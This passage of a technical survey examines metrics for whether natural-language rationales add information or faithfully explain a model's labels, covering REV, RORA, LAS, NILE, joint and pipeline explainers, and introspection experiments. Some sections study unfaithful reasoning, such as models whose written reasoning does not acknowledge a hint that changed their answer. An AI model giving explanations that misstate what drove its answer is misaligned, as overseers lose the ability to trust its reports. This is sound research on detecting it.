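V-information equals mutual information if V contains every possible function. When V is smaller, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. A rationale can likewise be useful because it states something that the evaluator couldn't work out from the question.

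Unlike mutual information, V-information also depends on direction. Xu and colleagues give the example of functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Rationales and labels can show the same asymmetry. If one limited model predicts labels from rationales and another predicts rationales from labels, their estimates may differ, and the Bayes identity no longer connects them.

To measure what a rationale adds to the input, the definition needs a baseline. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supplied one in their study of what neural representations encode:

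I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

The baseline B appears in both terms. Hewitt and colleagues explain why this matters with a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only where the word leaves it ambiguous. The representation alone predicts parts of speech worse than the word does, so subtracting the word's performance from the representation's gives a negative result, even though the representation adds information when combined with the word. A rationale such as "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" similarly adds to the question but is a poor substitute for it.

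These quantities are averages. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) introduced a version for single examples:

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

Here g is the best model in the family without the observation, and g′ is the best model with it. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. V-information can't be negative, but the pointwise value can, because an observation that helps on average may mislead the model in a particular case.

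### REV: information beyond a restated answer

If the baseline were the question alone, a rationale that restates the label would get a very high score. Chen and colleagues designed REV to prevent this by using a baseline that combines the question with the label. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the label is "refrigerator", the baseline sentence is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." For question answering, a fine-tuned T5 model writes these sentences. For inference pairs, the sentence comes from a template saying that the premise implies, contradicts or is unrelated to the hypothesis, and another model paraphrases it so that the evaluator can't just learn the template.

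Two copies of T5 Large serve as evaluators. Chen and colleagues trained both to predict correct labels, one (g′) from the baseline sentence b alone and the other (g) from b together with a human rationale. For any new rationale,

REV(x, y, r) = −log g′[b](y) + log g[r, b](y)

The label y can be the model's own, even if it is wrong. REV is positive when the rationale makes the label more likely and negative when it makes the label less likely. In a made-up example, g′ assigns a probability of 0.4 to "have fun" in the hamburger question. If the rationale about a good time raises this to 0.7, REV is log(0.7 / 0.4) = 0.56. A rationale that repeats the baseline leaves it at 0.4, for a REV of 0. "Hamburgers taste good" might lower it to 0.1, for a REV of −1.39.

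In real scores, this pattern is clearest for a question about how dogs communicate, where the label is "bark". The human rationale, which calls a bark "the sharp explosive cry of a dog, fox, or seal", scored 2.11. "Bark is covering", a knowledge-base sentence about tree bark, scored −4.37. Over 250 questions, the human rationales averaged 1.14, while knowledge-base sentences that contained the label but might not explain it averaged 0.26. The gap is smaller for some questions. For example, "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43 as a reason for putting a car in the driveway, just below the human rationale's 0.48.

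Chen and colleagues compared human rationales with three kinds from fine-tuned T5 models:

| Source of the rationale | ECQA | CoS-E 1.11 | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, for the correct label | 0.7943 | 0.2415 | 0.0752 |
| Model, for the correct label | 0.7806 | 0.4050 | 0.0079 |
| Model, after its own label | 0.5840 | 0.2308 | 0.0055 |
| Model, before its own label | 0.5599 | 0.1198 | 0.0047 |

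ECQA's human rationales score much higher than CoS-E's, which fits the known problems with CoS-E. The second row of the CoS-E column is harder to interpret, because the model's rationales outscore the human ones there. One question was what friends might do plenty of when they watch a film together. A CoS-E worker explained the answer "have fun" with "when the working day is done", which scored −0.27. The model's rationale repeated the question and ended "you might do plenty of fun", which scored 1.47. This is almost exactly the kind of empty restatement that REV should score near zero. Stating the answer a second time probably helped the evaluator pick out which words in the baseline sentence were the label.

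The ceiling explains part of the e-SNLI column. REV can't exceed −log g′[b](y), so if the evaluator can already predict the label confidently from the baseline sentence, no rationale can score much above zero. A baseline sentence stating that the premise implies the hypothesis nearly names the label "entailment". Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores to rationales that follow templates such as "A implies B". They may well be right, but the ceiling could have kept the scores of excellent rationales low too.

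Crowdworkers judged whether the four kinds of rationale justified the answers to 230 ECQA questions and, if so, how much information they added. Their ranking matched REV's, while LAS and rationale quality both ranked rationales written before the label above those written after it. This is modest evidence for REV, since it rests on the order of four averages, and REV's averages for the before-label and after-label rationales differ by only 0.024. On the 250 GPT-3 rationales, the sign of REV agreed with people's judgments of support 80% of the time. But those rationales came from a high-quality collection, so a metric that was positive for almost everything might also have agreed often.

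REV does not measure whether answers are correct. Chen and colleagues applied it to step-by-step reasoning from GPT-3 and LaMDA, an earlier Google model, on commonsense questions. GPT-3 answered 77% correctly and had an average REV score of 0.92, while LaMDA answered 59% correctly but averaged 0.99. For both models, right and wrong answers had similar score distributions, because most of the reasoning supported whatever answer followed it.

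### RORA: removing the words that leak the label

In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) criticized REV for this ceiling. If the baseline sentence reveals the label, H_V(Y | B) is close to zero, so the rationale can remove almost no uncertainty. This is likely with StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts. For example, if the baseline sentence says that Chuck Norris could ride a horse, an evaluator can predict with little uncertainty that the answer to whether he could is "true".

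RORA returns to the question as the baseline and tries to remove the leak from the rationale instead. If R_L is the part of the rationale that gives the label away, the target is

S(R) = I_V(R \ R_L → Y | X)

In ordinary sentences, nobody can cleanly separate R_L from the rest, so RORA approximates this in three stages.

RORA first trains a deliberately weak classifier to predict the label from the rationale alone. The classifier is too simple to follow an argument, so Jiang and colleagues expect it to rely on words that give away the label. A gradient-based method scores how much each token contributes to the classifier's predictions. RORA averages these scores over the dataset and treats tokens whose average exceeds a threshold as leaks.

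Jiang and colleagues trained a second model, a T5, to restore masked parts of a rationale from the question, the label and the surrounding text. They then had it refill the gaps left by the leaking words, once for each possible label. "The answer is True" becomes "The answer is False" in one version, while a fact about the size of horses should stay much the same. The correct label attached to the example does not change. This stage uses the reverse direction of the Bayes identity, since it changes words according to how predictable they are from the label.

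Finally, an evaluator trains on all the versions together, with a penalty for relying on words whose relation to the label changes between them:

loss = Σ_e [ L_e + λ · (gradient of L_e with respect to an output scale w, at w = 1)² ]

L_e is the prediction loss on version e. The gradient is zero only if making the evaluator slightly more or less confident wouldn't reduce the loss on that version. A predictor that relies on the word "True" would be right in one version and confidently wrong in the other, so it would be penalized. The RORA score is the average increase in the correct label's log-probability compared with a second evaluator that receives only the question.

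Deleting the leaks would be easier, but the gaps it leaves can be informative. Jiang and colleagues found that an evaluator could use the grammar around a masked word to guess that it was a negation.

They tested the metrics with four kinds of StrategyQA rationale. In the horse example, the gold rationale is "Chuck Norris is a person. Horses are bigger than people. People can ride horses." The leaky rationale is "The answer is True", and the third kind combines the gold and leaky rationales. The vacuous rationale rewrites the question and answer as a statement.

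| Metric | Gold | Gold plus leak | Vacuous | Leaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA, T5-base evaluator | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA, DeBERTa evaluator | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| Plain likelihood gain | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| Rationale quality | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

The third row gives the score from the start of this section, computed with an evaluator trained directly on questions and rationales. "The answer is True" raises it to 0.673, almost the maximum of log 2 = 0.693 for a question with two equally likely answers, while real facts raise it to only 0.121. REV also scores the leaky sentence above the facts. Its average for the gold rationales is slightly negative. True V-information cannot be negative, so this must come from imperfect training or chance in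 the test sample. LAS is undefined for the two kinds of rationale that always leak. Only RORA scores the gold rationales about equally with and without the leak, and well above the other two kinds.

The choice of evaluator still makes a large difference. With T5-base, the facts gave a gain of 0.115, which would raise a probability from 0.50 to 0.56. With DeBERTa, another pretrained language model, the same facts gave a gain of 0.381, which would raise it from 0.50 to 0.73. Scores also depend on λ. When λ is above about 100, the evaluator starts ignoring useful words too, and all scores fall toward zero.

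RORA's scores for model-written rationales also agreed better with human ratings. They averaged 0.283 for GPT-4, 0.253 for GPT-3.5, 0.100 for Llama2-7B and 0.061 for Flan-T5 Large. Crowdworkers' ratings for 229 questions, on a scale from −1 to 3, put the models in the same order, with averages of 2.69, 2.32, 1.16 and 0.39. For individual rationales, the correlation with human scores was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. The rationale quality metric also ranked the four models in the same order as the crowdworkers, so ranking sources of rationales is an easier test for a metric than resisting leaks.

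On ECQA, where each question has its own five options, a declarative sentence doesn't show which of its words are the answer. This leaves more information for a rationale to add, and REV works much better, scoring gold rationales 0.284, vacuous ones 0.013 and leaky ones −0.010. REV still has another flaw, which is that its evaluators never receive the original question. Jiang and colleagues report that restating the question earned 0.436 under REV, apparently on this dataset, which would be higher than the score for gold rationales. RORA scores the gold rationales 1.30 and the leaky ones 0.025, but its 0.325 for vacuous rationales is close to the 0.398 it gives to the human explanations in CoS-E.

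RORA treats words that predict the label across a dataset as shortcuts, but the LAS experiments showed that good explanations usually leak the label too. In "A man cannot knead dough while he sleeps", the word "cannot" helps predict the label "contradiction" and is also essential to the reason. If RORA changed it to "can", the evaluator would learn to ignore part of a sound explanation.

### Whether the explained model uses the information

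REV and RORA measure only the association between a model's label and its rationale. They are computed from the question, the label, the rationale and the evaluators, without the explained model's weights or probabilities. Two models that output the same label and rationale for a question therefore get the same scores, even if one used reasoning and the other used a shortcut. In the StrategyQA experiment, GPT-4 and the other models received the correct answer and wrote a rationale for it. RORA could rank these rationales even though they didn't explain any decision by the models that wrote them.

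An obvious remedy is to use the explained model's own probabilities. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, do this for reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They test sufficiency, meaning low uncertainty about the answer given the reasoning alone, with an outside model, and they state that sufficiency does not show that the explained model relies on the reasoning. To test for reliance, they block the model's answer tokens from attending to the reasoning and measure how far the distribution over answers shifts:

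KL-Nec = Σ_y p(y | x, r) · [ log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x) ]

The bracket contains the same likelihood score as before, now averaged over the explained model's own answers. A companion measure instead blocks access to the prompt to detect answers that bypass the reasoning.

Jia and colleagues checked these measures on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using cases where a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. Four language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. They found that it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, but KL-Nec ranked the two models in the opposite order. The ceiling may again be the reason. If the hint alone makes a model nearly certain, hiding the reasoning will barely change its answer, even if the reasoning openly discusses the hint. The companion measure was also problematic, because in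 a model trained to repair code it varied strongly and irregularly with how certain the model was of its answer.

The outside model's uncertainty ranked the two models correctly, as did gradient-based measures. But with only two models to rank, a useless measure has an even chance of getting the order right. Acknowledging a hint is also a narrow criterion, and the judges were language models.

*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) tracks how much each reasoning step reduces uncertainty about the answer, and *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) tracks the probability of the correct answer through the reasoning. Both are better suited to measuring whether reasoning helps than whether it is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), which includes information gain among its methods for detecting unfaithful reasoning, found only a weak association between correctness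 and faithfulness. *LIFT* (2025) comes closer to a causal test because it intervenes on the rationale, replacing a reasoning step and measuring the drop in the answer's log-probability.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, ask whether a model depends on the same steps that its reasoning presents as support. They draw a graph in which each step, and the final answer Y, has a set σ of earlier steps that suffice to derive it from the question q. The information that all the steps A provide about the answer then splits in two:

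I(Y; A | q) = I(Y; σ(Y) | q) + I(Y; A \ σ(Y) | q, σ(Y))

The first term is dependence that the written argument accounts for, and the second is dependence on other steps, which Liu and colleagues count as unfaithful. For example, a model might mention a professor's opinion, drop it, and finish with a calculation that appears to determine the answer. If the opinion still affects the answer after controlling for the calculation, it contributes to the second term.

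Adding up each of the two terms across all steps gives two totals for the whole response. The measure of unfaithfulness is the unfaithful total's share of their sum. This measure changed as intended when Liu and colleagues introduced hidden dependence. On mathematics and multi-step questions, unfaithfulness at the answer was associated with greater uncertainty, but only weakly or inconsistently with correctness.

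The result depends on the graph, because adding a step to σ(Y) moves information from the unfaithful term to the faithful one. Every term is also conditioned on the question. If a model ignores its reasoning and answers directly from a cue in the question, both terms for the answer are close to zero, so the measure doesn't count the shortcut as unfaithful.

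## Explainers trained jointly with the predictor and explainers trained separately

REV and RORA score a rationale without regard to the design of the system that wrote it, but the design could matter because a network that outputs both label and rationale may use the same input features for both. Joint and separate designs are hard to compare because they usually differ in more than whether they share weights.

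### The T5 comparison

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared a joint model with a pipeline on e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E, using T5-Base throughout. They trained the pipeline's rationale writer on inputs and human rationales, without labels, and trained its label model to predict the correct label from human rationales. To compare the two designs, they ran this label model on the rationales from each source and measured its accuracy. They also computed a rationale quality score for each source.

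| Measure | Source of rationale | e-SNLI | CoS-E 1.0 | CoS-E 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy from the rationale alone | Person | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
| | Joint model | 90.52 | 62.00 | 53.15 |
| | Pipeline | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |
| Rationale quality | Person | 7.77 | 21.26 | 19.09 |
| | Joint model | −0.86 | −6.21 | −6.06 |
| | Pipeline | −1.63 | −12.11 | −12.77 |

The joint model's rationales pointed to the correct label more often on all three datasets. The gaps on the two CoS-E datasets, 8.53 and 7.70 points, are nearly four times their standard errors if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. The e-SNLI gap of 1.41 points is less convincing because changing the learning rate moved accuracy by up to 1.58 points in these experiments.

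Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the pipeline did better on e-SNLI because that dataset has many examples of each label. It has 549,367 training pairs and three labels, so the rationale generator could learn what a typical entailment rationale looks like from about 180,000 examples. CoS-E 1.0 has 7,610 training questions and 6,387 different answer options, so most options appear only once or twice.

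### The joint model has already written a label

The joint model outputs its label first and then generates a rationale conditioned on that label, while the pipeline's rationale writer is not given a label. The two systems therefore differ both in whether the predictor and explainer share weights and in whether the explainer has a label when it writes the rationale.

The joint model's accuracy suggests how much the label matters. Its labels were correct for 90.81% of e-SNLI pairs, 64.84% of CoS-E 1.0 questions and 55.61% of CoS-E 1.11 questions. A reader who always recovered the joint model's label from its rationale would reach the same accuracies. The label model came within three points of these accuracies on every dataset. For a simulator that also has the input, adding the quality scores to its accuracy without rationales gives 90.09%, 62.95% and 55.69%. These figures are also very close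 to the joint model's accuracies.

This is not proof, because averages can match even when individual answers don't. But it fits a simple explanation in which the joint model first produces a fairly accurate label and then a rationale that supports it. The joint model's advantage would then come from the label, and sharing weights might contribute nothing. Wiegreffe and colleagues also credit the label, concluding that good rationales require training on the label as well as the input. Their experiment did not isolate the effect of shared weights, which would have required a separate rationale writer that also received a predicted label.

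Joint training also lowered accuracy. A T5 trained only to output labels scored 69.16% on CoS-E 1.0 and 61.75% on version 1.11, 4.32 and 6.14 points above the joint model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of themselves, cites more recent cases in which asking a model to explain itself made its predictions worse. A drop like this means the joint model makes somewhat different decisions from the label-only model, so its rationales can't simply be used to explain the label-only model's decisions.

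### How much the rationale leaves out

A pipeline that hides the input from its label model works well only if the rationale is sufficient. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this with human rationales, so that poor generated text would not lower the result. They compared the label model with another T5 that received the same rationales and the input:

| Dataset | Rationale only | Rationale and input | Gain |
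|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.67 | 98.72 | 1.05 |
| CoS-E 1.0 | 84.84 | 90.42 | 5.58 |
| CoS-E 1.11 | 68.63 | 80.84 | 12.21 |

They conclude that sufficiency is a poor assumption for CoS-E in particular. e-SNLI's gain was small, probably in large part because its explanations must make sense on their own, but there was also little room to improve. Adding the input still removed 45% of the remaining errors on e-SNLI, more than the 37% and 39% it removed on the two versions of CoS-E.

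The gain also combines the effects of missing information and bad annotation. If a rationale about rivers and valleys accompanies an unrelated question, a model given the question can answer it without using the rationale. Such cases raise the gain on CoS-E 1.11 but provide little evidence about whether a good explanation can stand alone.

An insufficient rationale makes a pipeline inaccurate, but it doesn't make the second step less faithful. A label model that reads "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" and wrongly picks "tasty" has still based its answer on that sentence and the options. The test is therefore a reason not to use pipelines for these tasks, but it doesn't show whether a joint model's rationales are more faithful.

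### Separating the two factors

The four systems of Hase and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of giving the explainer a label from the effect of joint training. In their serial systems, the label model takes both the question and the rationale as input. In their multi-task systems, a single T5 predicts the label and writes the rationale in separate passes, and the rationale is not an input to the label prediction. Each design has a reasoning version and a rationalizing version, and the explainer is given a label only in the rationalizing version. The table gives their LAS scores with 95% confidence intervals.

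| Source of rationale | e-SNLI | CoS-E 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task, reasoning | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −7.07 ± 3.59 |
| Multi-task, rationalizing | 4.34 ± 4.12 | −1.31 ± 4.04 |
| Serial, reasoning | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 |
| Serial, rationalizing | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 10.32 ± 3.39 |
| Person | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 14.73 ± 3.84 |

Subtracting one row from another gives the effect of changing one factor. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the interval for the difference has a half-width of

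h = √(h₁² + h₂²)

where h₁ and h₂ are the half-widths for the two scores. For the multi-task systems on e-SNLI, the effect of a label is 4.34 − (−15.83) = 20.17, with a half-width of √(4.12² + 1.81²) = 4.50. The other differences follow in the same way:

| Change | e-SNLI | CoS-E 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a label, multi-task | +20.17 ± 4.50 | +5.76 ± 5.40 |
| Adding a label, serial | +6.19 ± 4.61 | +6.56 ± 3.85 |
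| Joint training, reasoning | −16.38 ± 2.01 | −10.83 ± 4.03 |
| Joint training, rationalizing | −2.40 ± 6.12 | −11.63 ± 5.27 |

A label raised the score in all four comparisons, though only barely beyond the margin of error for the multi-task systems on CoS-E. Joint training lowered the score in all four, and the interval excludes zero in three of them.

The intervals are only approximate, because the systems answered the same questions. They also leave out the variation between training runs, which was large. When Hase and colleagues retrained everything with two more random seeds, the effect of a label in the multi-task e-SNLI system was 7.67 and 6.87, compared with 20.17 in the first run. But across three runs, two datasets and both designs, adding a label raised LAS in all 12 comparisons, and joint training lowered it in all 12.

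The multi-task reasoning system scored lowest on both datasets in every run. It is also the only one of the four in which neither output depends on the text of the other, so only the input and the shared weights can keep the label and rationale consistent. The model might predict "neutral" in one pass and write a rationale for "contradiction" in the other. Hase and colleagues attribute the low score to non-leaking rationales that mislead the simulator. Such mismatches would produce rationales of this kind, so shared weights alone evidently did not keep the rationale in line with the label.

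The serial systems' higher scores don't establish that sharing weights does harm, because their label model also receives the rationale as input, and that could explain the difference. A cleaner test would compare the multi-task reasoning system with two separate networks, neither of which receives the other's output.

### Why the two studies are compatible

Wiegreffe and colleagues found that joint rationales were better, while the figures from Hase and colleagues favor the serial systems. The conflict mostly disappears once each system has its place among the four. The self-rationalizing T5 corresponds roughly to the multi-task rationalizing system, and the pipeline to the serial reasoning one. Going from the pipeline to the joint model therefore adds a label and joint training together. The corresponding LAS differences are the sums of the two effects:

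e-SNLI: 20.17 − 16.38 = 3.79

CoS-E 1.0: 5.76 − 10.83 = −5.07

With half-widths of 4.21 and 4.44, the first difference is not clearly different from zero, and the second, on CoS-E, favors the serial system. The CoS-E difference was not consistent across runs, at −1.50 and +3.87 in the other two.

Much of the remaining difference between the two studies' results comes from their metrics. Accuracy from the rationale alone gives full credit to a rationale that states its label, while LAS limits that credit. Without the leakage adjustment, the results of Hase and colleagues look much more like those of Wiegreffe and colleagues. Given the input and rationale, the simulator used by Hase and colleagues predicted the multi-task rationalizing system's labels with 99.97% accuracy on e-SNLI and 92.31% on CoS-E, and the serial reasoning system's labels with 93.87% and 82.21%. The studies also used different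 targets. Wiegreffe and colleagues scored predictions of the correct label, so their joint model also gained from giving better answers.

Another disadvantage of the pipeline was that its label model did not receive the question. The pipeline answered 53.47% of the CoS-E 1.0 validation questions correctly, compared with 66.74% for the serial reasoning system, whose label model did receive the question. The systems differ in other details, such as how they choose among the options, but hiding the question probably explains most of the gap.

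### Earlier designs for natural language inference

Before T5, Camburu and colleagues built both kinds of system for e-SNLI from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. Their predict-and-explain model had a test accuracy of 83.96%, almost the same as the 84.01% of a classifier that gave no explanations. It labeled 80 of the first 100 test pairs correctly, but only 34.68% of its explanations for those 80 were correct.

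Camburu and colleagues' explain-then-predict model writes an explanation and passes only that to a label classifier. Accuracy fell to 81.59%, while the share of correct explanations in a hand-checked sample rose to 49.8%. A version with attention, which lets the model focus on different words of the two input sentences as it writes, reached 81.71% accuracy and 64.27% correct explanations. Camburu and colleagues took this as a reason to be more confident that correct labels were based on the right reasons.

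The order of the two steps may have had little to do with the improvement. The researchers chose the predict-and-explain model's settings by label accuracy alone. They chose the explain-then-predict models' settings by how well the models predicted the words of human explanations. Attention, which produced almost half of the total gain, was available only to the explain-then-predict design. The share of correct explanations also measures only how plausible the explanations are.

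Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, question whether writing the explanation first makes it the reason for the label. Human explanations in e-SNLI tend to have a different form for each label. People explaining an entailment label often write that one thing "implies" another, while those explaining a neutral label often write that something doesn't have to be the case. The explainer may therefore choose a label and encode it in the sentence's form, and the classifier can then recover the label from that form without following the argument.

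### Label-specific explanations in NILE

Kumar and Talukdar designed NILE to test whether the label depends on the explanation. They fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2, each on the human explanations for one label (entailment, contradiction or neutral). Each copy writes an explanation for its label for every sentence pair. A second model, based on RoBERTa, reads the pair and all three explanations and scores each label. The system then reports the explanation for the highest-scoring label. This design is close to the serial rationalizing design.

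They tried three ways of scoring the labels. The "independent" version scores one explanation at a time, along with the sentence pair. The "aggregate" version also lets a bad explanation for one label count as evidence for another. For example, if the best available argument for entailment is "A dog is a cat", the pair is probably a contradiction. The "append" version puts all three explanations into a single text and doesn't restrict how the model uses them.

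In the independent version, the scoring model could still use an explanation's form to identify which label it is for, and then decide from the sentence pair alone whether that label is right. To discourage this, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples in which the explanation has the right form but belongs to a different sentence pair. The model learned to score these explanations below the matching one.

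They then tested the systems by removing parts of the input and by replacing each explanation with one of the same type from another randomly chosen pair. The table gives the percentage of correct labels on the validation set.

| System | Everything | Pair only | Explanations only | Shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append, ordinary training | 91.7 | 91.2 | 72.9 | 88.5 |
| Independent, ordinary training | 91.6 | 33.8 | 69.4 | 88.1 |
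| Aggregate, ordinary training | 91.6 | 33.8 | 74.5 | 89.6 |
| Independent, with mismatched examples | 91.3 | 33.8 | 46.1 | 35.3 |
| Aggregate, with mismatched examples | 91.2 | 33.8 | 40.7 | 31.6 |

The append version hardly needed the explanations, since removing them lowered accuracy by only half a point. The independent version with ordinary training needed an explanation of each type but made little use of its content. When the explanations were shuffled so that each came from an unrelated pair, accuracy dropped only from 91.6% to 88.1%. Shuffling is more informative here than comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which suggest heavy reliance because the model fell to chance without the explanations and reached 69.4% with nothing else. The fall to chance follows from the design, because without explanations the model receives the same input for every label.

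With mismatched examples in training, shuffling the explanations reduced accuracy to about chance, so this model's label does depend on whether the explanation fits the pair. Judging the fit may require little more than comparing words, because an explanation from a random pair is usually about a different subject. A model could reject a sentence about dogs for a pair about swings this way. The shuffling test also closely resembles the training examples. Subtler changes, such as reversing the logic of a relevant explanation, would be a harder test. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that the system could have learned other shortcuts.

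Their human evaluation shows that readers can learn little about this dependence from the explanations alone. In the baseline, a classifier chose the label using only the sentence pair. The system then reported the explanation for that label from the same three GPT-2 models, so the labels could not depend on the explanations. Annotators still accepted an average of 81.4 of the baseline's first 100 explanations, compared with 82.4 for the independent version trained with mismatched examples. The baseline's test accuracy was also slightly higher, at 91.49% against 90.73%.

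### Explanations by the model itself and by another model

The T5 and GPT-2 explainers needed human rationales to learn from. Current models can explain their answers when asked, so the question is now whether a model explains its own behavior better than another model can. If it doesn't, its explanations may be no more than good guesses from general knowledge. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that models' explanations of their own behavior are unlikely to come from introspection.

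The swap experiment by Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with ones from another model that had given the same answer. The other model always came from a different family, and the observers came from neither family, so a shared writing style should not have helped the observers. The table gives the normalized gain in the observers' accuracy, averaged over three models per family.

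| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

Mayne and colleagues attribute the small advantage of a model's own explanations to privileged self-knowledge, which is information a model has about itself that an outsider lacks. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and part of the advantage might come from explanations that summarize this reasoning. But the Gemma models, which don't write such reasoning, also had an advantage, and the researchers see this as evidence of introspection.

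A model's own explanations could predict its behavior better than another model's explanations do, even if it has no access to how it reached its answers. In the swap, the other model was explaining its own answer and had no information about the model whose behavior the observer had to predict. Suppose one model gives a lot of weight to chest pain when it assesses heart disease, and another gives more weight to age. Each would tend to mention that factor in its explanations and rely on it in new cases. The first model's explanations would then predict its own behavior better, even if it wrote them by considering the patient afresh. A stricter test would use an outside explainer that had studied many of the first model's answers.

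Randomness in the models' answers also limits what any explanation can achieve. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns against judging faithfulness from a single run, because the same prompt can produce different answers and explanations. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit by sampling repeated answers from two models. An observer who always knew the most likely answer would have had a normalized gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

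### Training a model on facts about its own computation

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, replaced human rationales with the results of experiments on a model. They intervened on this target model, recorded the outcomes, and fine-tuned an explainer model to predict them in words. The explainer was either a copy of the target or a different model.

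In the experiment closest to label explanation, the target, Qwen3-8B, answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change when the hint was removed and, if so, what the new answer would be. The researchers tested this by removing the hint, and they chose the examples so that the answer changed in about half of them. In a second experiment, the target completed a factual sentence while the researchers replaced part of its internal activity with activity from a similar sentence about something else. The explainer had to predict the effect on the output. The table gives the percentage of explanations that were fully correct.

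| Explainer | Removing the hint | Replacing internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 5.0 |

Without training, Qwen explained itself very poorly, predicting a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases. After training, it explained itself better than Llama did, by 25 points for hints and 10 points for internal activity.

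The explainer can predict what the target would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, since a copy of Qwen will usually give Qwen's answer. The hint result therefore doesn't require Qwen to inspect its own computation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this task resembles earlier work on whether models can predict their own outputs. Replacing internal activity is a stricter test, because the explainer has to work out the effect of a state that doesn't come from the text it is reading.

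A third experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target, asked explainers what kinds of input activate a given internal feature. It helps to rule out the possibility that Qwen is just the better explainer, since here Llama did better than Qwen. A language model compared each description with a reference description, and the scores run from 0 to 100:

| Explainer | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 |
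| Llama-3-8B, the previous version | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version tuned to follow instructions | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with internal states aligned to the target's beforehand | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without that alignment | 63.9 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 |

Two close relatives of the target explained it as well as it explained itself, while a much larger 70-billion-parameter model from the same family did worse. Li and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how similar the explainer's internal activity is to the target's. Two results for the larger model support this. Its internal states differ in size from the target's, so it needs a conversion between them, and learning that conversion in advance raised its score on single features by 10 points. On complete internal states, a different score rose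 from 12.6 to 33.8.

Even the self-explanations in these experiments come from a second network, which starts as a copy of the target model. Only the copy is trained, so its weights differ from the target's by the time it produces explanations. Li and colleagues note that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense. They trained a copy so that the explanations would describe the original model, since training the target itself would also have changed the behavior they wanted to explain.

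## Adding noise to see whether label and rationale fail together

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether a trained joint model uses the same information for its label and its rationale. They added noise to the input and checked whether both outputs broke down at the same point, a property they call robustness equivalence. If both outputs depend on the same computation, noise that ruins one should also ruin the other. This test is more direct than comparing joint and separate systems, which doesn't show whether a particular joint model uses the same information for both outputs.

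A given amount of noise can have four outcomes:

| | Rationale stable | Rationale unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Label stable | Consistent with association | Evidence against association |
| Label unstable | Evidence against association | Consistent with association |

Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that the outputs can't be strongly associated if only one is stable. This conclusion may be too strict, because a label is a choice among a few options. Noise could cut the model's probability for "entailment" from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing the label, while a rationale of a dozen words can change in many more ways. A difference in stability might therefore mean only that the label is a coarser measurement.

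### Noise on the embeddings

The model in the experiment is the label-first, self-rationalizing T5. It turns each input token into a vector of numbers, called an embedding. Wiegreffe and colleagues left the trained weights alone and added random noise to every embedding at inference:

ẽ_i = e_i + ε_i,  ε_i ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here e_i is the embedding of token i, and the noise ε_i has mean zero and variance σ² in each dimension. The scale is specific to T5's embeddings, so a variance of 20 might have a mild or severe effect in another model.

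For labels, they counted how many predictions differed from the noise-free ones and also measured accuracy. Rationales are harder to score because a label can have several valid rationales and a change of wording may not matter. The researchers therefore used rationale quality, the gain in a simulator's accuracy on the correct label. They plotted the measures against σ² and checked whether the steepest changes came at the same noise levels. They compared the curves by eye, without a statistic or a threshold for how similar they must be.

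On CoS-E, label accuracy and rationale quality remained stable up to a noise variance of 15. Label accuracy fell most between 15 and 20, and rationale quality reached its minimum at 20. On e-SNLI, most label changes occurred between 15 and 30. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that label and rationale are strongly associated on all three datasets.

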